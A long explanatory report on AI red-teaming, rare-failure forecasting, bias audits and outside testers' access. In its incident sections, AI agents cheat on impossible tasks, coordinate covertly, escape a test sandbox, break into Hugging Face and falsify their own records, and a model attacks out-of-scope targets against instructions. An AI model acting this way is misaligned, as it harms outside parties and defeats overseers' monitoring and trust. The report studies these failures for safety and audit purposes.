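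In an invented example, a tester tries 1,000 queries on the hiring assistant. The riskiest query makes it leak a file 1% of the time, and the tenth riskiest does so 0.1% of the time. The tenth riskiest is about as risky as the worst query the tester would expect to find among 100. So as the number of queries grows from 100 to 1,000, −ln p for the worst query, where p is its chance of causing a leak, falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is as follows.

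| Number of queries | −ln p | Chance that the riskiest query leaks a file |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% (forecast) |

An ordinary test that asks each query once may not reveal a single leak, but the forecast is that at least one of 100,000 users will send a query that has about a one-in-eight chance of leaking a file each time it is asked.

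The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate things like the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume it follows the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives a straight line on this kind of plot. They offer reasons to expect this for language models, but the main evidence for the assumption is how well the forecasts work.

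### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a simpler curve to all the scores instead of the top ten. They reported the errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into the factor by which a typical forecast was wrong.

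| Forecast | Typical error, top-ten method | Typical error, simpler curve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the single worst query | About 50 times | About 250 times |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one failure overall | About 20 times | About 300 times |

Many of these probabilities were tiny, so a forecast could be off by a factor of 50 and still correctly indicate that the risk was negligible. The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler curve, which matters because a low forecast gives a developer false confidence.

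Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled whole responses and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Forecasts of the worst query's risk were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, but the largest set had only 10,000 queries. In some cases, the worst query in the small sample failed less than half the time, while the worst in the large set failed more than half the time. The forecast predicted this change in 75% of these cases.

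Researchers also studied behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They gave a Claude model about 100,000 sets of instructions for jobs such as sales or medical advice, and asked it multiple-choice questions on topics like resisting a shutdown. The forecasts were good here too, but a model's choice between two written options may be weak evidence of what it does when it has real tools.

The overall risk could be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. For example, a vendor that blocks every prompt with a failure rate above 1% could still have many prompts with failure rates just below 1%.

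### When the forecast fails

Jones and colleagues assume that queries in deployment come from the same source as the test queries. They didn't study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new purposes for it. A forecast based on ordinary applicants' questions therefore can't be relied on for an attack that somebody posts online next month.

The ten points can also mislead, because a different sample of queries would produce a different top ten and a different line, and a small sample may not contain any queries from the extreme tail. The researchers could check forecasts only for sets of queries up to about a thousand times the size of the sample. They think the line could extend to billions of queries, but generating that many to check would be too expensive.

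Some faults also give no warning. Suppose the hiring assistant leaks a file only when two applicants with the same name apply on the same day. Every other query has a leak probability of zero, so the top ten scores contain no trend to extend. The method works best when the risk rises gradually from one query to the next, as it seems to with jailbreaks but may not with database errors.

A red team that searches directly for the worst query avoids some of these problems but has others. Jones and colleagues point out that it may find failures too rare to matter in practice, and may miss common ones if it looks in the wrong place. They suggest using both search and forecasting, since the two depend on different assumptions. Forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Using forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attacks, the researchers picked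 the better one 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made a large difference. Always picking the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time.

### Newer methods

The closest thing to a replication is *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, or 7,725 queries. It measured the risk of a random 30% of the queries and used that to predict the probability that the rest would include one above a given level of danger. The predictions matched the results well. This was a much easier test, though, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split would put paraphrases of nearly every request in both.

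Another family of methods reaches a rare failure in stages. A tester finds the prompts whose responses are in the worst tenth, generates more prompts like those, keeps the worst tenth again, and so on. Six stages reach responses with a probability of about 0.1⁶, or one in a million, after perhaps a few thousand trials. Multiplying the fractions gives the right probability only if the new prompts stay in proportion to how often people would really send them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) criticizes ordinary adversarial search mainly for ignoring this requirement, so that the search shows how a model fails but not how likely the failure is. The paper's own method works through rising levels of severity, and the researchers used it on twelve models to estimate how often a prompt makes a model use an extreme amount of computing resources.

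Methods that steer towards failures also cause many of them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this may be dangerous when the failures are severe, and the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show that tests can do real damage. The paper instead proposes training agents so that a line through their worst scores on a few tasks predicts their worst score in deployment. That could help a developer, but an employer that has already bought an agent can't retrain it to make it easier to test.

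Comparing methods is also hard, because a forecast of one in a million and a forecast of zero look equally good until the failure happens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a scoring rule that handles estimates of zero and lets testers penalise an underestimate more heavily than an overestimate.

### GPT-6 Astra in two simulations

UK AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unrequested attacks on out-of-scope targets in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It completed attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

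The 29.2% is a rate per simulated run and doesn't predict the rate among customers. UK AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, which is normal for its work. Its *Incident Report*, about a different test, explains that it uses "deliberately permissive conditions" to find out what a model can do. The instructions also affected the rate, though Astra still completed attacks occasionally when told explicitly that only the listed local systems were in scope. UK AISI's main caveat is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently, and nobody knows whether that raised or lowered the rate.

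A version of the earlier formula shows what is missing. If one real task in 100,000 put Astra in a similar situation, and it behaved as it did in the simulation, the rate from those tasks would be

0.00001 × 0.292 = 0.00000292,

or about one in 340,000 tasks. If working filters stopped nine out of ten attacks, it would be one in 3.4 million. Both of the added numbers are invented, because the simulation didn't measure them.

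OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra's rate was therefore about 0.06% of tasks. If the flags were independent, the gap between the models is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

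Both rankings could be right, since Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday coding and worse in the unusual situation that UK AISI built. But OpenAI could count only the misbehaviour it detected, and it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI may therefore have flagged Astra less often partly because its misbehaviour was harder to detect. OpenAI's tasks are probably the better guide to ordinary coding work at OpenAI, and UK AISI's test is better evidence that the severe failure is possible. Neither shows how often the models misbehave when the public uses them.

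### Why severity needs its own judgment

A severe failure does grave harm even if it happens only once. The chance that it happens at all may matter more than its average rate, and no number of harmless conversations makes up for the harm.

Organisations often multiply frequency by severity to get an expected harm. This works well for a delivery company that loses thousands of parcels a year and knows what they cost, but badly when both numbers are guesses. Suppose people use a system ten million times a year, and its failure rate is somewhere between one in ten million and one in 100,000, which means 1 to 100 failures a year. If each failure could cost anywhere from $1,000 to $1 million, the expected harm is between $1,000 and $100 million. A manager who picks a number from the middle of that range has learned almost nothing, although the number will look precise in a report.

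Past failures may not help much in estimating the average cost of a failure, because that average can depend on an event that hasn't happened yet. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost $100 and the other costs $10 million. The average is about $10,100. Someone who has recorded 100 failures has a 90% chance of having seen only $100 failures, and in that case would estimate the average at $100. One expensive failure would then raise the estimate about a thousandfold.

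Testers can judge severity without waiting for a failure. They can check which files the hiring assistant can open, how many it could reveal at once, and what a stranger could do with them. An applicant hiding from a violent former partner could explain why a leaked address is far worse than a leaked job history. If the employer removes home addresses from the files the assistant can open, the worst possible leak becomes less harmful, even though the likelihood of a leak remains just as uncertain.

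## Can red-teaming find bias, and can audits find severe failures?

Red-teaming can find bias, including kinds an auditor wouldn't have known to look for, but it can't measure how much worse a system treats one group in ordinary use. Auditors can find severe failures that testing before release missed, if the failure or its early signs appear in the records and somebody reads them in time.

### Google DeepMind's STAR

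When a red team looks for bias rather than leaked files, testers tend to attack the prejudices they already know, and people disagree about which responses are offensive. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that Google DeepMind designed to address both problems.

In STAR, a program writes the instructions for every attack by filling in a template. It sets the rule the tester should try to get the model to break, how aggressive the tester should be, and what kind of use to imitate, such as entertainment. The tester chooses a topic. If the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes, the program also picks a group to target, such as Asian women. Because the program chooses at random, the attacks spread fairly evenly across groups, and researchers can compare the results much as they would in an experiment.

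In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed proprietary model, averaging about 16 turns. Two people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from definitely breaking the rule to definitely not breaking it, and explained their ratings. Medical professionals rated the medical conversations, and members of the targeted group usually rated attacks on that group. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read both explanations and rated the conversation too.

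The researchers also had outsiders rate some of the attacks, to test whether matching raters to groups mattered. Members of the targeted group thought the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The figure for outsiders is uncertain. The paper's text gives 30% and a table gives 39%, but the same table gives 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, and a combined rate can't be lower than both its parts. The difference is clearest for hate speech, where members found a violation in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%. The gap for stereotypes was only three points and could easily be due to chance.

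Members of the group objected more often to indirect references and to flattering stereotypes, while outsiders were more easily reassured by a disclaimer. If the hiring assistant told a recruiter that people of an applicant's ethnicity are naturally obedient workers, a reviewer from another group might not object.

The researchers also matched half of the attackers to the group they attacked, but this made no significant difference to their success. The evidence therefore supports matching the people who judge the responses more than it supports matching the attackers.

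The model was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender. But combinations of the two did matter, and the model produced more stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. An auditor who compared only men with women and one race with another could have missed this. Weidinger and colleagues describe their tests of particular combinations as exploratory, so they need repeating before anyone relies on the pattern.

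Arbitration settles individual cases but doesn't remove the disagreement between raters. Their agreement was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Some disagreed about whether a fictional story containing a stereotype breaks the rule, or whether the attacker is to blame for tricking the model. A different panel could report a different attack success rate for the same conversations.

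Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of their attacks with those of attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers and the DEF CON volunteers in two earlier exercises, and with those of 3,165 conversations that real users had flagged because the model behaved badly. A computer sorted samples from all four sources into twenty topics. The table shows the share of each sample that fell into each of five topics.

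| Topic | Flagged by real users | STAR | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Software and image analysis | 13% | 0% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 2% | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| Help with malicious acts | Under 1% | 1% | 21% | 1% |
| Personal and financial data | 1% | Under 1% | 3% | 13% |

STAR's testers concentrated on bias, as its designers wanted. But none of the three red teams spent much effort on the topics that users complained about most, partly because STAR's testers couldn't upload documents, which real users often can. Complaints are also a poor guide to bias, because someone who receives a mildly stereotyped answer may not notice anything wrong.

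### Singapore's multilingual challenge

STAR tested only English conversations, and its attacks on groups varied only race and gender. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a broader red-teaming exercise with the non-profit Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, took part in person, and more than 300 people joined online. They tested four models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, in English and in regional languages.

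Before the challenge, experts from each country agreed on the kinds of bias that mattered most there. The Indian experts included caste, which an American auditor might well leave out. Participants then had to write prompts as a well-meaning user would, and in half a day they collected 1,335 biased responses. Questions that sounded complimentary were particularly good at drawing out bias, such as which Chinese city is the richest or which South Korean province has the prettiest people. Some responses were better than expected. One model, for example, acknowledged the funeral rites of an indigenous group in Sulawesi, Indonesia.

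The percentages in the summary are easy to misread, because they are shares of the successful prompts. IMDA reports that 69.4% of the successes came from prompts in regional languages and 30.6% from English ones, and takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. That would follow only if participants had tried both about equally often. Suppose they had made 3,000 attempts in regional languages and 1,000 in English. The success rates would be

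Regional languages: 926 ÷ 3,000 = 31%

English: 409 ÷ 1,000 = 41%,

so the English safeguards would have been weaker. IMDA acknowledges that the participants' own language skills affected the split and calls its observations indicative.

Similarly, 86.1% of the successes needed only one prompt, but the scoring system encouraged single prompts because IMDA wanted to turn them into automated tests later. IMDA also concludes that cultural bias is "not uncommon in everyday use". The participants imitated everyday users, but they were looking for bias and earned points for finding it. Their results show that an innocent-sounding question can produce a biased answer, but not how often people ask such questions.

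An exercise like this is most useful for giving auditors something to measure. An Indian tester who knows that surnames can signal caste might notice that the hiring assistant recommends applicants with certain surnames for cleaning jobs. An auditor who had planned to compare only men and women would not otherwise have checked for this. To find out how many applicants lose interviews this way, the auditor would need to compare real shortlisting decisions or submit many paired résumés. The employer probably has no record of applicants' caste, so paired résumés may be the only option.

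IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that the 2026 challenge, which had more than 80 participants from 14 countries, turned from bias to data leakage in AI applications. An IMDA spokesperson warns in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that safeguards that look strong in English can fail when users switch to another language or to regional slang. A filter against data leakage might, for example, block an English request for a rival applicant's address but allow the same request in Thai.

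### Four companies' tests of their own models

Developers also look for bias before they release a model. In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Shieh and Monroe-White (2025) reviewed ten reports in which OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic described tests of their own language models, and found 23 evaluations of bias or discrimination. They counted 17 that "see red", meaning that the testers assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased response or started from openly hateful material. They also found a notable lack of realistic tests in education, creative work and public policy, where people were already using the models.

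In one popular test, a model reads about two pupils, Nancy and Donald, who stay behind to talk to their maths teacher, and must then answer who is bad at maths. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model could get every such question right and still treat people unequally when it writes freely. When researchers asked for a story about a star student who mentors a struggling one, a model made John the star and Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico, the struggling student.

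A single story like that breaks no rule, since some pupils from Mexico do struggle. The harm comes when a class reads fifty stories and the struggling pupil nearly always has a Latin American name. A red team that grades one response at a time would pass each story, but an auditor could find the pattern by collecting a thousand stories and counting the names.

Shieh and Monroe-White also criticise using language models as graders. Such a grader may rate a victim's account of racist abuse as toxic because it mentions the abuse. A company that trains its model to avoid toxic text may then silence the victim.

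Their criticism has some weaknesses. Their definition of "seeing red" is broad, and they say the 17 evaluations fit it to varying extents. Shieh helped write the study that used the story prompt, and researchers invented that prompt, just as they invented the companies' tests. The study shows that bias can appear without provocation, but it doesn't measure how many teachers encounter it. The company documents in the review also date from 2024 or earlier.

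OpenAI's tests are the best reply to the review, because they show that developers no longer look for bias only by provoking it. The company's 2024 name-swap study, described earlier, started from real ChatGPT conversations, and its 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking reports a later version of the test. Neither version assumes a hostile user, and OpenAI uses the results to estimate how often harmful stereotypes occur in typical use.

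But the reply covers only part of the complaint. The newer test covers only gender, and a language model did the grading in the original study. The test changes the user's name, so it would also miss the story about John and Maria, where Maria is a character the model made up.

Developers could add that hostile users deserve attention because they can do the most damage. Shieh and Monroe-White were sceptical, and cited a 2024 study of biological attacks to argue that models hadn't raised catastrophic risks above existing levels. In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's systems without anyone asking them to, which made severe failures harder to dismiss, at least in computer security.

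### What logs and incident reports can show

After release, an auditor can look for severe failures in a system's usage logs and in reports from people who noticed something wrong. Logs can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. They also include ordinary uses, so the auditor can estimate how often a fault occurs. For the hiring assistant, a program could search every reply for an address that doesn't belong to the applicant who asked. Over a year it might find the leak that occurs once in 50,000 conversations, which a test of a few thousand conversations would probably have missed.

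Measures that protect applicants' privacy can make this search impossible. If the employer deletes chats after 30 days, an auditor who hears about a leak in the third month may have no chats left to examine from when it happened. If the employer removes names and addresses before handing over the logs, the auditor can't tell whether an applicant received their own address or a stranger's. One way around this is for the employer to run the search on its own computers and give the auditor only the suspicious cases, but the auditor then has to trust that the employer searched all the logs.

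Incident reports have a different gap, since people often don't know they were harmed. An applicant whose address leaked sees no sign of the leak, and the person who received the address may not report it. A woman whom the assistant ranked too low learns only that she didn't get an interview. A small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

Companies can fill some of these gaps by searching their own records after someone else reports a problem. Anthropic learned that its models had broken into three organisations only when it went back through old test runs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

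### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to do so. Its test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into software through one specified weakness. The agents weren't supposed to reach the internet or each other, but they could install software from a shared internal server. They found ways to leave each other messages on that server and to reach the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

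Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted detection. SecurityBrief UK explains that the company uses a language model to sort significant security signals from routine activity. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the attack three days later. It then had AI agents work through more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct what had happened. According to The Record, the safety filters of leading commercial models hindered this analysis, presumably because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker.

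OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in its research systems on 19 July. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The companies could connect the activity in OpenAI's systems to the attack on Hugging Face only by comparing records.

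### What METR established from the records

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, they analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but took part to help the other agents.

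The trouble started when the agents couldn't complete some tasks and looked for a way to cheat instead. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but thought that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't switched on such a check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the imagined grader worked.

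OpenAI's account puts more weight on agents trying to find or steal solutions. The difference affects what a developer should fix. Hiding the solutions better would help against agents trying to steal them, but an agent that already has the answer might still attack to disguise how it got it.

METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of at least one action. All the cases it found were small experiments, and it saw no sign that agents had hidden anything important, although it couldn't rule that out. An auditor of a conventional hiring tool doesn't have to worry that the tool will edit its own records.

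The investigators checked whether their data were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, they estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could not read it all, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Its analysis contained mistakes and sometimes favored the agents. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive.

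METR has strong evidence of what the agents did and how they cooperated, but much weaker evidence of how the behaviour arose, because OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though METR says it disclosed any removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR admits that some of its decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by how the report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators.

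### Could an audit have found the danger earlier?

An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have found the danger weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI's own chronology supports this.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
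| 12–13 May | Agents in training leave each other notes on the shared server, and one uses an exposed Hugging Face login token | None that OpenAI describes |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | None that OpenAI describes |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff trace it to ExploitGym agents using the server to communicate | On-call staff advise that the test can continue |
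| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the server, and staff find that agents have taken administrator control | OpenAI replaces the server, blocks the weakness and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board | None until the alert of 19 July |

The failure was largely organisational. OpenAI's staff already knew the most important facts by 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't grasp that the agents were cooperating, so on 5 July the company treated the problem as a faulty server, which it repaired. An audit in the broad sense would have examined who receives such alerts, who can stop a test and whether anyone had to explain the agents' behaviour before testing resumed.

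After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning in millions of earlier runs and found another warning. In the training runs it examined, agents had increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. Agents had communicated without authorisation about as often as before, but the serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. An auditor who counted only how often agents communicated would have missed the rise in serious cases. OpenAI also knew what to look for by then, whereas an auditor in June would not have known.

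Even a modest random sample might have worked during the July test. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 40,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 3% of them, and a sample of 100 transcripts would have had a

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95%

chance of including at least one. A reader would still have had to spot the messages in a transcript that could run to millions of words. In May the behaviour was probably much rarer, and the auditor would have needed to search for it.

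The auditor couldn't have predicted that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face together. But by the end of May, agents had already escaped onto the internet and used other people's credentials, including several from Hugging Face. That was reason enough to stop the tests, whatever the agents might have attacked next. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the late-May activity to the July break-in.

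An annual audit would almost certainly have come too late. Only two months passed between the first notes and the attack, and the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. Somebody with the authority to stop a test has to review the logs continuously.

A red team could also have helped by attacking the test environment before OpenAI put agents in it. It might have found the weaknesses in the shared server, and fixing those would have closed some of the agents' ways out. The red team would have been less likely to reveal that agents with impossible tasks would organise themselves to look for other ways out. OpenAI now recommends that organisations use AI red teams to check their defences continuously.

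The incident proves that the failure is possible, but it can't show how often customers' agents would behave like this. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models running with the instructions and software that customers use were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems. An auditor would need customers' logs to check that.

The table sets out how well each method deals with faults in the hiring assistant and in tests like OpenAI's.

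| Failure | Red team | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| A gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates | May find a biased response, but can't measure the gap | Measures it, with enough applicants |
| A local stereotype missing from the auditor's list | Finds it, if the testers know the culture | Misses it until somebody adds it to the list, then can measure it |
| A stereotype that appears only across many responses | Usually misses it when grading one response at a time | Measures it by collecting many responses |
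| Recruiters who read only the first page of a ranking | Misses it | Finds it by watching recruiters and measures its effect on invitations |
| A leak that only a hostile prompt causes | Finds it and measures the attack success rate | Misses it unless an attack has succeeded and left a record |
| A leak in reply to an ordinary question | May miss it while trying cleverer attacks | Finds and measures it, if the logs are complete |
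| Agents that break out of a test | Finds ways out by attacking the test environment | Finds early signs, if somebody reads the logs in time |
| A severe failure that has left no trace so far | May find it, but can't rule it out | Misses it in the logs, but can check how much harm the system's permissions allow |

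## Who may test, with what access, and what does the law require?

OpenAI's staff could read their agents' transcripts weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The outsiders who later examined the attack saw those transcripts only because OpenAI invited them. Most testing of AI systems involves a similar trade-off, in which the people with the most access have the least freedom to choose their questions and publish the answers.

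### Insiders, contractors and outsiders

Contracts and company policies vary, but testers are usually in one of these positions.

| Tester | What they can see | Who chooses the questions | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own staff | The model, its logs and the people who built it | The vendor | The vendor |
| A contracted firm | Whatever the contract allows | The vendor and the firm, by negotiation | Often the vendor, at least for confidential details |
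| An outsider with no contract | The product that the public can use | The outsider | The outsider, at some legal risk |

A contracted firm is a third-party evaluator only if it doesn't work under the vendor's direction. Labeling its report "independent" doesn't prove that it meets this condition.

Gillespie and colleagues note that non-disclosure agreements can keep insiders from warning the public. AI companies also don't always promise to check their own safety work. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the documents in which twelve developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Seven scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company could have internal auditors that its framework doesn't mention.

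Companies also bring in outsiders on their own terms. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI listed three ways her company does this: it recruits outside red-teamers to look for new risks, works with specialist organisations on particular subjects, and supports independent research into better tests.

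Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that such programmes are a poor substitute for independent access because the company decides who gets in. From informal discussions with colleagues, they had the strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, and that researchers without such contacts might never hear back. We can't tell from these discussions how common the problem is.

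Auditors paid by the companies they audit also have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) cites air pollution studies that found fabricated data from both regulated companies and their outside auditors.

### What each kind of access can show

Many outside auditors of AI models have only black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares this with access to the model's internal workings and to the developer's records of how it built the model. Auditors of a system in use may also want records of outcomes and interviews with staff.

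| Access | What a tester of the hiring assistant could conclude | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone | Changing a name changes the ranking, or a certain prompt leaks a file | Why it happens, and whether untried inputs do worse |
| Model internals | Which part of the model produces the fault, and whether a stronger search finds others | How often real applicants meet the fault |
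| Development records | The vendor trained the assistant on recruiters' past choices | Whether that choice has harmed anyone |
| Outcome records | Women received fewer interviews than men with similar qualifications | Whether the software or the recruiters caused it |
| Staff interviews | Recruiters say they read only the first page of a ranking | Whether they do what they say |

Access to a model's internals helps testers most when they are designing attacks. They can calculate a gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use it to search for inputs that make the model fail. Testers who see only outputs have to guess which change to a prompt might work. Using gradients is harder with text than with images, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, but researchers have found ways round the problem. Some of the resulting prompts look like gibberish,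 so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them.

Keeping a model's internals secret doesn't fully protect it from this kind of search. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searching an open model and trying the results on the closed ones. An auditor with only black-box access can use the same method, but may miss faults that only the closed model has.

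With deeper access, a tester can also retrain a copy of the model on a few harmful examples. If a dangerous ability quickly returns, the developer's safety training hid it but did not remove it. This matters if customers can retrain the model or a thief might steal it. Even access to the probabilities the model assigns to each word is useful, for instance in the forecasts of rare failures described earlier.

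A model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If a classifier couldn't predict from the model's internal state whether a user was conservative or liberal, the chatbot would have little basis for pandering. But methods for reading internal states are still immature, and a tester who finds no signal may have looked in the wrong way. Finding a signal also doesn't prove that the failure is present. The hiring assistant's model can almost certainly distinguish men's names from women's, but its rankings may not depend on that distinction.

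*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, which lets auditors test a system through its outputs, is the minimum for an informative audit because it gives concrete evidence about that particular system. That seems right, since an auditor who gets only documents has to rely on the vendor's account of what the software does. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong for language models that can recognise a fairness test, as in the earlier hiring experiments.

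Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An outsider also can't easily separate the model from the filters around it. If the hiring assistant refuses to reveal an address, the model may have declined or a filter may have caught the reply. If it was the filter, a vendor that later replaces it could expose the fault.

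Records about the people affected are sometimes more useful to an auditor than more access to the model. An auditor who wants to know whether women lose interviews would learn more from the employer's hiring records than from the model's internals, just as the hospital study depended on patients' health records.

Developers worry that outsiders with deep access could leak a valuable model. Casper and colleagues suggest three precautions. The developer could run an auditor's analyses through a remote interface without handing over the model. It could host auditors in a secure room, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Or the law could impose confidentiality duties like those on financial auditors. The remote interface is the least intrusive, but some combinations of results would let an outsider reconstruct parts of the model, so somebody would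 have to settle disputes over what an auditor may request.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Red teams try to provoke outputs that most AI companies' terms of service forbid users to seek. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Losing an account may also leave a researcher unable to finish other projects. Some researchers therefore choose less risky subjects, or share their findings only with people they know.

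In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, told the Stanford workshop that the law should also explicitly protect tests for bias and other harmful outputs. Under the current policy, a researcher who looks for leaks in the hiring assistant may be better protected from prosecution than one who looks for sexism. Neither has much protection against the vendor, which can still close an account or sue.

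Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to offer two "safe harbours" to good-faith researchers who follow a company's disclosure rules. The company would promise not to take legal action against them (the legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (the technical one). Because a criminal could also claim to be doing research, Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or non-profits vouch for testers, or giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Vouching would probably favour people at well-known institutions, and researchers could appeal only after the company had interrupted their work.

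A vendor also can't give consent for the people whose data it holds. A tester who extracts a real applicant's address has exposed that person, whatever the vendor promised. A safer test would be to have two volunteers apply for a job and see whether one can obtain the other's file.

### Disclosure and the unpublished NIST exercise

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately, give the company time to fix it, and then publish. AI testers have no such settled procedure. At the Stanford workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described his practice as little more than writing a paper and posting it online. He said it is unclear whom to tell when a flaw lies in a model that other companies use in their products. A leak from the hiring assistant might come from the model, the vendor's filter or the employer's database permissions. If the flaw is in the model, the makers of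 hundreds of other products may need the warning.

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, which adapts the procedure for disclosing security vulnerabilities to AI. It includes a way to settle disputes over whether something is a flaw. Security researchers rarely need this for a stolen password, but a vendor and a tester could easily disagree about whether a response is biased. Withholding a report until the flaw is repaired can keep a working attack from attackers, but when the flaw is an unfair ranking, applicants may need to hear about it quickly to challenge it.

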